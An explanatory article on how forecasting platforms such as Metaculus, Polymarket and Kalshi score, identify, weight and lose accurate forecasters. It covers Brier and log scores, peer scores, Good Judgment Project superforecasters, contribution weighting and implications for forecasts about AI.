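# How forecasting platforms weight, reward or lose their most accurate participants, and what this does to forecasts about AI

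## How forecasting platforms work and how accuracy is scored

A forecasting platform collects many people's forecasts of events and combines them into a published aggregate forecast. The aggregate is usually a probability, such as a 35% chance of a recession this year, but is sometimes a date. People consult these platforms about elections, wars, inflation and, increasingly, the progress of artificial intelligence. Some contributors are more accurate than others, and how a platform treats them affects the forecast it publishes. The size of this effect depends on how the platform combines forecasts and how accuracy is measured.

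### Polls, markets and bookmakers

In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities and a formula combines them. Metaculus works this way. Anyone can sign up and enter, say, 10% for a war before 2035. According to *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' overview of its method, forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for prizes and places on a leaderboard, and many take part because they enjoy it. The site's public aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median (the middle value when the forecasts are sorted) that gives more weight to newer forecasts but not to forecasters with better records.

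In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Polymarket and Kalshi are the best-known examples. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* argues that the price can be read as a probability because a contract that pays $1 on an event with a 40% chance is worth 40 cents on average. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying at 40 cents, and the buying pushes the price up. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 US midterm elections and $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

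A bookmaker, such as DraftKings or FanDuel in the United States, sets its own prices and takes the other side of its customers' bets. Suppose it sells a $1 contract on Yes for 63 cents and one on No for 42 cents. If it sells equal numbers of each, it collects $1.05 per pair, pays out $1, and keeps 5 cents whatever the outcome. But if the true chance of Yes is 70%, a customer who knows this gains an average of 7 cents on each Yes contract, and the bookmaker loses the same amount. On a prediction market, another trader bears that loss, because the platform, as Fidelity puts it, "does not take a position on the outcome".

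Most of a bookmaker's customers don't pose this threat, because only the minority who hunt for value cost it money. Gouker and Ramsey (2026) point out in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing* that DraftKings and FanDuel have dominated legal American sports betting without usually offering the best prices, while Betfair, an exchange with good prices, remains a small part of online betting.

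### One question, from opening to resolution

Metaculus illustrates its poll with a yes/no question that stays open for five days and draws three forecasters. Before the question opens, moderators edit its text, which must state exactly what will count as Yes. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after the question opens so that the first few forecasts do not sway the later ones. The forecasts then run as follows.

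| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | – | – |
| Cedar | – | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Community Prediction | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Cedar joins on the second day and Bailey withdraws after the third. Bailey's withdrawal could be automatic, because by default Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. When the outcome is known, a Metaculus administrator resolves the question, here as Yes. An administrator can also declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question rests on a false assumption or has a gap in its wording. Ambiguous and annulled questions do not count towards anyone's score.

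Now put the same question on a market. At first there is no price at all. On Polymarket one appears when two orders fit together: Alex offers 60 cents for a Yes share, Cedar offers 40 cents for a No share, and since the two make exactly $1 the system creates one share of each. Both think they have a bargain. Alex values the Yes share at 80 cents, and Cedar, who gives the event a 20% chance, values the No share at 80 cents too. From then on the site displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, so that a bid of 34 cents and an asking price of 40 cents appear as 37%. (If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last trade instead.)

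Polymarket resolves questions without an administrator. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to object. If someone objects, a second proposal follows, and if someone objects to that too, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome. Disputed cases take four to six days. On Kalshi, a staff member decides, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Once the question resolves Yes, Alex's share pays $1, a gain of 40 cents, and Cedar's pays nothing.

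Both kinds of platform judge forecasts by a question's written rules, which sometimes differ from the event forecasters had in mind. Kalshi's contract *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which would pay out if an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2026, at one point cost 30 cents. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Polymarket had a market on the same feat, but its rules named two outside projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, as the sources for settling it. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, lists 929 traders and about $1 million in volume for that market. The last trades priced No at 99.9 cents, which left anyone who had foreseen the July scores and kept their Yes shares with a tenth of a cent per share.

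Careful drafting reduces this risk. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a poll question about the academic benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, specifies which organisation's ranking to use, which column of its table to read, and at what hour.

### The Brier score and the log score

The simplest measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

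$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. The log and Brier scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens but lowers it by 2.3, from −4.6 to −6.9, if it does not. The same move barely worsens the Brier score when the event does not happen, because that score can never be worse than 1. A forecaster who said 0% and was wrong would have a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

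Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they believe. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the score were the probability given to the correct answer, and a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance. Saying 80% would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while saying 100% would score 0.80, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

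Metaculus rescales the log score into a "baseline score". On a yes/no question, a 50% forecast scores 0 and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100. The formula is $100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual outcome. The same forecaster, who believes the probability is 80%, can expect these scores from different answers:

| Stated probability | Baseline score if Yes | Baseline score if No | Expected baseline score | Expected Brier score |
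|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +48.5 | −73.7 | +24.1 | 0.170 |
| 80% | +67.8 | −132.2 | **+27.8** | **0.160** |
| 90% | +84.8 | −232.2 | +21.4 | 0.170 |
| 99% | +98.6 | −564.4 | −34.0 | 0.196 |

Saying 90% does better four times out of five, and the fifth time costs more than the other four gained. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If the forecaster's true belief is $q$, the expected score works out to

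$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest, at zero, when $p = q$.

The first term is the difficulty of the question, and it makes raw Brier scores hard to compare. A perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on questions whose true chance is 50% but about 0.05 on questions whose true chance is 5%, so a person who sticks to easy questions will look highly skilled. Metaculus addresses this with its peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Alex ends the five-day question with +96, Bailey with +10 and Cedar with −106. Metaculus averages each score over the question's lifetime, so Bailey earned nothing for the two days after withdrawing.

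### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is necessary for a good Brier score but far from sufficient. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about those frequencies, is also calibrated and scores a better 0.09.

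Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so one surprising result is poor evidence about it. In August 2026 both Polymarket and Kalshi gave Francesca Hong overwhelming odds of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary, and Hong lost. According to *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the loss dented the markets' reputation for near-infallibility. But if prices are well calibrated, about one in ten events priced at 90 cents will fail to happen.

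### Why averaging helps, and when it fails

On the second day of the Metaculus example, the three forecasts were 80%, 60% and 20%. With a Yes outcome, their Brier scores are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, which average 0.28. The plain average of the three forecasts is 53%, which scores better, at 0.22. The squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so the combined forecast can't score worse than its members do on average. Its advantage over their average score grows as their forecasts spread further apart.

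It can easily do worse than its best member. Alex alone scored 0.04. Nobody could have known from this question, on the second day, that Alex would be the most accurate, but a hundred earlier questions on which Alex had beaten the other two would have been evidence of it.

How much averaging helps depends on whether forecasters' errors are independent. If each forecaster misses the best available estimate by about 20 percentage points, in random directions, the errors largely cancel, and the average of 25 forecasters misses by about 4 points (20 divided by the square root of 25). If they have also all read the same misleading poll, which pushes every forecast 10 points too high, the average of 25 misses by nearly 11 points and the average of a thousand by just over 10. Adding more forecasters cannot bring the miss below 10. Metaculus attaches the same condition to its own claims for the wisdom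 of crowds, saying that errors cancel "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

The Wisconsin primary may have been an example of this. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi presumably saw the same polls and each other's prices, so agreement between the two sites was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts. Forecasts about AI are open to the same problem, since most forecasters follow the same few laboratories and the same news. In the Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked when an AI would win gold in the programming olympiad. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, but the aggregate of 41 forecasters was 28 November 2025, almost ten months later. One question isn't enough to tell whether the forecasters shared a bias or were unlucky.

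Adding forecasters can also make a combined forecast less accurate if the newcomers are worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting programs ("bots") with ten Pro Forecasters, people Metaculus selects on their track records and pays for particular projects. On a scale where zero means a tie, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 points per question, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

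### What a platform can do with an accurate participant

Wilson's result is a reason to be selective about forecasters, and a platform with good records can do this by giving more weight to its accurate participants. Metaculus did so until November 2024 in a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to weight each user. A platform can also pay accurate participants, either by hiring them, as Metaculus does with its Pro Forecasters, or through contests. Metaculus (2026) put up $5,000 for the Metaculus Cup that runs from August 2026 to January 2027. A bookmaker has the opposite incentive and may lower the maximum bet it accepts from a customer who keeps winning.

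A platform can also lose its most accurate participants, often without noticing. When Bailey withdrew, the Community Prediction fell from 60% to 50% on a question that resolved Yes, although nobody had changed their mind.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Metaculus runs contests for AI forecasters but by default excludes them from the Community Prediction.

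## How platforms find out who is accurate

A platform must identify its accurate forecasters before it can give their forecasts more weight, pay them or turn them away. The direct evidence is their record on resolved questions, but luck accounts for a good part of any record. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance will still look wrong on about three in ten of them.

### Telling skill from luck

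In a hypothetical set of questions, the best available estimate is always 50%. An average forecaster misses that estimate by 20 points in a random direction, so they say 70% on about half the questions and 30% on the rest. A slightly better forecaster misses by 15 points and says 65% or 35%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.2900 and 0.2725, so the better forecaster leads by an expected 0.0175 per question.

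On a single question the outcome swamps that lead. Suppose the average forecaster says 70% and the better one 35%. If the event happens, the average forecaster scores 0.09 and the better one 0.42. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.12. Across all the combinations of forecasts and outcomes, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from its own average) of 0.25, fourteen times the lead. Over $n$ questions the standard deviation of the average gap shrinks to $0.25/\sqrt{n}$, and the chance that the better forecaster has the better score is about

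$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.0175\,\sqrt{n}}{0.25}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its middle.

| Resolved questions | Chance that the better forecaster is ahead |
|---|---|
| 25 | 64% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 400 | 92% |
| 800 | 98% |

Statisticians often treat a lead as more than luck once it is twice its standard deviation. Here that takes (2 × 0.25 / 0.0175)², or about 816 questions. Someone who completes two questions a week would need almost eight years.

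A platform can do better by comparing each forecaster's score with the average for everyone who answered, because averaging many people's scores cancels out most of their luck. The standard deviation of the gap then drops to 0.15, and the number of questions needed falls to about 290. Bad forecasters are much easier to spot. Someone who misses by 40 points, saying 90% or 10%, has an expected score 0.12 worse than the average, and about 45 questions are enough to show it.

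Luck distorts rankings most at the top of a large crowd. Among a thousand average forecasters who each answer 100 questions, about 190 will beat the crowd's average score by at least 0.0175 through luck alone. A leaderboard that mixes these average forecasters with a few better ones will have many lucky people near the top.

### What the peer score corrects, and what it misses

Real forecasters also choose their questions, and answering only easy ones can improve a Brier score by more than ten times the lead in the example. People who wait also have an advantage, because most questions get easier as their closing date approaches and evidence accumulates.

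The peer score deals with both problems by comparing people on the same question at the same moment. If $N$ people have a forecast standing and $p_i$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to what happened, then

$$\text{Peer}_i = 100 \times \left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \ln p_j\right)$$

On the second day of the five-day question in the last section, Alex had given 80% to the outcome, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%. Alex's log score was −0.22 and the average of the other two was −1.06, a difference of 0.84, or 84 points. The day counted for a fifth of the question, so it added 17 points to Alex's total. Subtracting the others' average removes the effect of a question's difficulty. If everyone says 50%, every log score is −0.69, and if everyone says 5% and the answer is No, every log score is −0.05, but every peer score is zero in both cases. Forecasters also gain nothing by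 waiting, because they score zero for the time before their first forecast.

Metaculus introduced the peer score in late 2023. The older Relative score compared each forecaster with the median of the others' forecasts. Because that median is more accurate than most individual forecasters, typical users scored below zero, which Metaculus says many found demoralising. The change also separated users' scores from the Community Prediction, so the company could change its aggregation method without affecting those scores.

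Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their peer scores divided by their total coverage, which adds up the share of each question's life for which they had a forecast standing. According to its *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus treats any total coverage below 30 questions as 30. A newcomer who keeps a forecast standing throughout one question and scores +150 on it therefore ranks at +5, behind someone who has averaged +10 over 60 questions.

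Questions that can resolve early in only one direction can also distort the ranking. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolving No at the end. A forecaster who says 99% on all ten looks very accurate next week, when about five have resolved, all of them Yes, but the rest resolve No five years later. Metaculus therefore assigns each question in advance to the ranking for its full scheduled period, even if it resolves early. Questions of the form "Will an AI do this before 2030?" can also resolve early only as Yes.

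Peer scores still depend on who else forecasts on the question. Someone who gave 60% to the outcome earns +18 if everyone else gave it 50%, and −22 if everyone else gave it 75%. A forecaster who answers questions that attract the best forecasters will therefore look worse than an equally skilled one who answers questions the best forecasters ignore.

Copying is harder to deal with. The Community Prediction is more accurate than most individual forecasters, so anyone who copies it and keeps their forecast up to date will earn a positive peer score on average without contributing any information. Metaculus limits this in tournaments by giving more weight to the early period, when the Community Prediction is hidden, and sometimes by scoring only that period.

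Even among people who do their own work, a person's accuracy score may not reflect how much they improve the aggregate forecast. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, of whom 19 give the same answer and one gives a very different one. That one may have information the others lack, but all 20 will earn the same score in the long run because they are equally skilled. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an alternative, the contribution score, which measures how much worse the aggregate forecast gets when a person's forecasts are left out.

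### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known large-scale attempt to find accurate forecasters began in 2011, when IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, written by some of the participants, describes questions on topics such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. Each group could use any methods it liked, and the group with the lowest Brier score won.

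The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had launched, won by a wide margin each year, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other groups after the second year. The whole tournament, which ran until 2015, involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016).

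*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited through email lists, professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations and word of mouth, and required a bachelor's degree. Recruits spent about two hours on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and another hour on training. More than 80% were men, and their average age was 36. The project then put them into experimental groups. Some forecast alone, some forecast in teams that could share information, and from the second season some traded in a play-money market.

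Each of the four seasons lasted about nine months and had between 85 and 147 resolved questions. The project scored every forecaster's standing forecast every day, so an out-of-date forecast kept hurting their score. If someone skipped a question, they received a typical score for their group, which removed the reward for avoiding hard questions.

After each season the project invited the top 2% of each group to become "superforecasters". They spent the next season together, mostly in elite teams, and could attend workshops with their travel paid. They kept the title unless they dropped out or asked to return to the ordinary groups. By the fourth season there were 261 superforecasters.

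The first season had only 85 questions, so some of the first superforecasters had surely been lucky. People chosen for an extreme result tend to score closer to the average next time, because the luck that helped them does not repeat. The Good Judgment Project is the main evidence on how large this effect, called regression to the mean, is in forecasting.

### How much of the lead lasts

Superforecasters seemed to avoid regression to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by the project's researchers, reports that superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics.

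For comparison, ordinary participants' rankings carried over only partly from one season to the next. Atanasov and colleagues measured the correlation between the rankings of people who forecast in the same kind of group in two consecutive seasons. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. In prediction polls, it was 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the play-money markets, it was only 0.25 and 0.18. One large bet can decide a trader's earnings for a season, which is also a problem with real money on Polymarket.

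A correlation of 0.4 means that forecasters keep, on average, about 40% of their lead over the middle of the group the following year. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the middle in the first year and about one in the next, which is better than roughly 83% of forecasters. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because the comparison left out everyone promoted to superforecaster, and removing the strongest people from a group usually lowers a correlation.

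Superforecasters' lasting lead may also have come partly from their teammates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. The project invited everyone who qualified, so no randomly chosen set of equally good forecasters stayed in the old groups for comparison.

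One result from the third season fits that explanation. All the superforecasters were in elite teams by then, and those returning from an earlier elite team had Brier scores about 13% lower (better) than those newly promoted from working alone. The newcomers had just come top of their groups, so they were not weak forecasters. The returning members may have learned from a year in an elite team, or the least committed of them may have dropped out before they could be counted.

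But skill also lasts among people who never had this help. Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone, randomly split each person's questions into two halves, and compared accuracy on the halves. The correlation was 0.74, although each half averaged only about 21 questions. This is higher than the correlation between seasons, and one likely reason is that the halves come from the same period, so a person's effort raises both scores, whereas effort can change from one year to the next. The sample also excluded people who rarely updated their forecasts.

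These correlations are high for so few questions because real crowds contain forecasters who are much worse than average, and a short record is enough to identify them. The correlations do not mean that 21 questions can separate the best forecaster from the tenth best.

In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues found that the combined forecast of 139 superforecasters was still more accurate than that of 430 ordinary team members, with a Brier score 23% lower across 136 questions. The project had chosen the superforecasters based on their performance in earlier seasons, so luck on the fourth season's questions could not have affected who was selected.

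### What predicts accuracy

A platform has no track records when it launches, and none for new users who join later. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested several other signs of skill on the same 515 forecasters. In this table, a positive number means that forecasters who showed more of that sign were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of their questions | 0.74 |
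| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning with numbers and patterns | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |
| Having an advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Answering many questions | −0.25 |

Credentials and confidence were almost useless for identifying accurate forecasters. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, those whom governments and journalists consulted more often tended to be more overconfident (correlation 0.33). Forecasters whose estimates stayed close to the crowd's tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.60), which gives platforms a way to judge people before any question resolves.

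After closeness to the crowd, the best predictors of accuracy available before questions resolved were updating in small steps and updating often. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants over two years of the tournament and found an even stronger correlation, 0.49, between frequent updating and accuracy. This is partly because people who return to a question have seen more news, and the daily scoring rewards that. But the accuracy of people's first forecasts alone had a correlation of 0.62 with their overall accuracy on other questions, so frequent updating doesn't fully explain skill.

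Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied how soon a forecaster's track record predicts accuracy better than tests do. They used data from a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In its first season, in 2018, 326 volunteers each made at least five forecasts on a set of 188 questions. The researchers estimated each person's skill from the first 10 questions to resolve, then the first 20, and so on up to 80, and used each estimate to predict accuracy on the remaining questions. Before any question had resolved, the only predictors were education and tests of intelligence and thinking style. Once 20 had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than the tests did.

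At that early stage, though, "past performance" mostly meant the number of forecasts a person had made, which predicted later accuracy better than the person's scores until about 40 questions had resolved. This is unsurprising because a score on 20 questions is partly luck, while the number of forecasts directly reflects effort.

The second season, in 2019, used 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had to make at least five forecasts per session. Since everyone was active, activity was less useful for identifying accurate forecasters, and scores were the best way to identify them as soon as any were available. The correlation between accuracy on the earlier and later halves of the questions was 0.36 among the volunteers and 0.54 among the paid workers.

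Himmelstein and colleagues also tried item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that better separate strong forecasters from weak ones. With 80 questions resolved in the first season, a model using these scores, together with test results and personal details, accounted for 57% of the differences between people in later accuracy. The same model accounted for 34% when it used ordinary averages adjusted only for question difficulty. A simpler method that adjusted for both difficulty and timing did about as well as item response theory when the researchers checked the predictions on a separate set of questions.

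### How Metaculus chooses its Pro Forecasters

Metaculus uses much of this evidence to select the Pro Forecasters it pays for particular projects. Metaculus' *FAQ* requires at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience and forecasts in several subject areas. Among those who qualify, the company looks for the highest combined position on three leaderboards over different periods. The leaderboards rank average peer scores, total baseline scores and comments. Peer scores count for most, but a candidate needs good results on all three.

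A record of 75 questions is weak evidence of a small advantage. The slightly better forecaster in the earlier example would have about an 84% chance of being ahead of the crowd's average after 75 questions, but many other people would be ahead by luck. The rest of the procedure does more to separate skill from luck, because someone who was lucky in one period is unlikely to be equally lucky in the next. Evidence also supports the requirement to cover several subjects, since the correlation between experts' calibration inside and outside their own fields was only 0.39 in Tetlock's study.

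The other two leaderboards measure something besides accuracy. Adding up baseline scores rewards people who answer many questions, although such people were less accurate on average in the Good Judgment Project. The comment ranking depends on upvotes from other users. Metaculus wants Pros who explain themselves clearly and disagree politely with their peers, because organisations that commission forecasts want the reasoning as well as the number. It also considers people who have proved themselves elsewhere, but a Metaculus user with excellent scores who never comments has little chance of becoming a Pro.

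## Counting accurate forecasters for more

Few questions have a team of Pro Forecasters. On most, a platform has to combine the forecasts of whoever takes part, and if it has track records, it can give the better forecasters more weight. How much this helps depends on the weighting formula and on how reliably the platform can identify the better forecasters.

### Weights in log odds

Three forecasters give an event 60%, 70% and 90%. The median is 70% and the plain average is 73%. Many aggregation formulas average the log odds instead, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. On this scale the step from 90% to 99% is more than six times as long as the step from 50% to 59%, so very confident forecasts pull harder. If forecaster $i$ says $p_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the combined probability $P$ comes from

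$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The log odds of the three forecasts are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. With equal weights they average 1.15, which converts back to 76%. If the platform counts the third forecaster double for having the best track record, the average rises to 1.41, or 80%.

Doubling the weight of accurate forecasters changes the aggregate less in a larger crowd. If ninety people say 70% and ten accurate forecasters say 90%, equal weights give 73%, and doubling the weight of the ten gives 75%. The ten would each need nine times the weight of the others to match the ninety combined, which would raise the aggregate to 82%.

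Researchers usually base such weights on more than accuracy. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses a method from Atanasov and others that weights forecasters by how many forecasts they have made on the question and how accurate they were on earlier questions. If none of a person's questions has resolved, the method leaves accuracy out. It then recalibrates the combined forecast, and repeats the calculation whenever someone makes a new forecast to give the aggregate as of that moment.

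### The forecast combination puzzle

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy often does no better than a plain average of their forecasts. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle, and the usual explanation is that a platform has to estimate the weights from limited and noisy records.

The hypothetical forecasters from the last section show how this happens. Ten people answer a question. Five are average and typically miss the best available estimate by 20 points, five are better and typically miss by 15, and their errors are independent. With equal weights, the combined forecast typically misses by 5.59 points. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of each person's typical miss, so each better forecaster should count 1.78 times as much as an average one. These weights reduce the combined forecast's typical miss to 5.37 points, which is only 4% less.

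The platform gets that improvement only if it knows who the five better forecasters are. If some of the five people it weights more heavily are the wrong ones, the result is as follows.

| Better forecasters among the five with heavier weights | Typical miss of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.37 points |
| 4 | 5.55 points |
| 3 | 5.72 points |
| 0 | 6.21 points |
| (Equal weights for all ten) | 5.59 points |

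After 25 resolved questions per person, a platform can expect to pick about three of the five correctly. That is better than chance, but its forecast is still worse than if it had ignored track records. It would need nearly 200 questions per person for the two forecasts to be equally good.

Weighting helps more when forecasters differ more in accuracy. If the five average forecasters missed by 40 points instead of 20, equal weights would give a typical miss of 9.6 points and ideal weights 6.3. The platform would also need far fewer questions to tell the accurate forecasters from the average ones. So a platform has most to gain from weights if its crowd includes many careless or inexperienced people.

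In a Metaculus flu tournament that ran from October 2023 to March 2024, forecasters predicted each week when flu hospital admissions would peak in ten US states and how high the peak would be. A research summary that Metaculus' christian posted reports that the performance-weighted combination of their answers tended to be more accurate than the equally weighted one. The researchers suggest that this was because it gave experienced forecasters much more weight than inexperienced ones. It was also more certain around the time of the peak, unlike the equally weighted version.

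Both versions still underestimated the height of the peak early in the season, and the performance-weighted estimate of its date was too late until the peak had passed. Results from ten states in one flu season also amount to far fewer than ten independent tests, because the same wave moves through all of them.

### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed weighting forecasters by the contribution score described in the last section. Using Brier scores, forecaster $i$'s contribution over $K$ resolved questions is

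$$C_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(B_k^{-i} - B_k\right)$$

where $B_k$ is the Brier score of the whole crowd's average forecast on question $k$ and $B_k^{-i}$ is its score with person $i$ left out. A positive contribution means that the person helped. The model drops everyone whose contribution is not positive and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

On the second day of the five-day Metaculus question, the average of all three forecasts scored 0.218.

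| | Forecast | Average without them | Its Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 40% | 0.360 | +0.142 |
| Bailey | 60% | 50% | 0.250 | +0.032 |
| Cedar | 20% | 70% | 0.090 | −0.128 |

If this were the only evidence, Cedar would not count, and Alex would count more than four times as much as Bailey. In practice the platform would average over many questions first.

A forecaster can have a good individual score without improving the crowd's forecast. If nine people say 95%, a tenth also says 95% and the event happens, the tenth has an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 but a contribution of zero. If nine people say 30%, a tenth says 55% and the event happens, the tenth has a mediocre Brier score of 0.20 but improved the crowd's forecast. Weights based on individual scores would favour the person who matched the crowd.

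Budescu and Chen tried the model on 1,233 judges who forecast almost 200 current events. It beat both equal weights and weights based on each judge's own accuracy. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) then applied it to several years of results from the geopolitical tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Chen writes in *Contribution weighted model*, a set of slides on that work, that the model does best when some of the crowd have had training or worked in teams. We would expect this from the arithmetic of the combination puzzle, since training and teamwork make forecasters differ more from one another.

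Contributions are a poor basis for rewards, however, because the contribution score is not a proper scoring rule for the individual. If one person believes 55% and nine others say 30%, an honest forecast moves the average to only 32.5%. Saying 100% moves it to 37%, which is closer to what the person believes, so a forecaster who wanted to maximise their expected contribution would exaggerate. A platform can use contributions to set weights without much harm, but paying people by them would damage the forecasts.

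### Small crowds of the best

A platform can also count only its best forecasters and weight them equally. It then doesn't have to estimate precise weights, but it must still decide whom to include and how many.

Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes research on "select crowds" by Jack Soll, Rick Larrick and Albert Mannes, who ranked judges by past performance and averaged the judgments of only the top few. Their data included the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional economists' forecasts of economic indicators. Across simulations and 90 existing datasets, select crowds of five people were accurate in a wide range of settings. Soll says the method is meant for cases where there might be "30, 40, maybe 100 people" to ask.

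Fantasy soccer provides a much larger test, with millions of people picking players from the English Premier League and earning points according to how those players perform. Researchers who analysed these choices found that they could identify in advance smaller crowds that beat the whole crowd. Many participants would even have done better by copying the strategy of one person with a good record.

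If everyone's errors are independent, five people usually shouldn't beat a hundred, even if the five are better forecasters. The average of the 25 forecasters in the first section missed by 4 points, while the average of five people who each miss by 15 misses by 6.7. To match the 25, each of the five would have to miss by only 9 points. But when all 25 had read the same misleading poll, their average missed by nearly 11, and five experts who saw through the poll would easily beat them. The case for a select crowd therefore depends on whether the best forecasters avoid the errors that the others share. If they make the same mistakes, choosing the top five gains little and loses the benefit of averaging more people.

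Researchers can test several sizes of select crowd instead of choosing one in advance. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) used a neural network to rank the forecasters separately for each question in the IARPA tournament, which allows for the fact that a person may be good at some subjects and poor at others. It tried including different percentages from the top of each ranking, and compared the results with the more usual method of weighting everyone by past scores.

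Atanasov and colleagues recommend that managers move towards "small, select crowds". But the 139 superforecasters in their fourth-season comparison outnumbered the entire pool Soll has in mind, and teamwork may explain part of the superforecasters' lead.

### How Metaculus weights forecasts

The weights in the Community Prediction depend only on the order in which people forecast. Metaculus keeps the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from 1 (the oldest) to $N$ (the newest). Forecast number $n$ has a weight

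$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the Community Prediction on a yes/no question is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 8,100 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest 12 hold half of the total. As a rule of thumb, about $\sqrt{N}$ people must forecast or update to change the Community Prediction substantially, which means 10 people in a crowd of 100 and 32 in a crowd of 1,000. (The five-day example seems to use a plain median. On its fourth day it combines Alex's 80% with Cedar's newer 20% to give 50%, whereas the formula would give Cedar more than half of the weight.)

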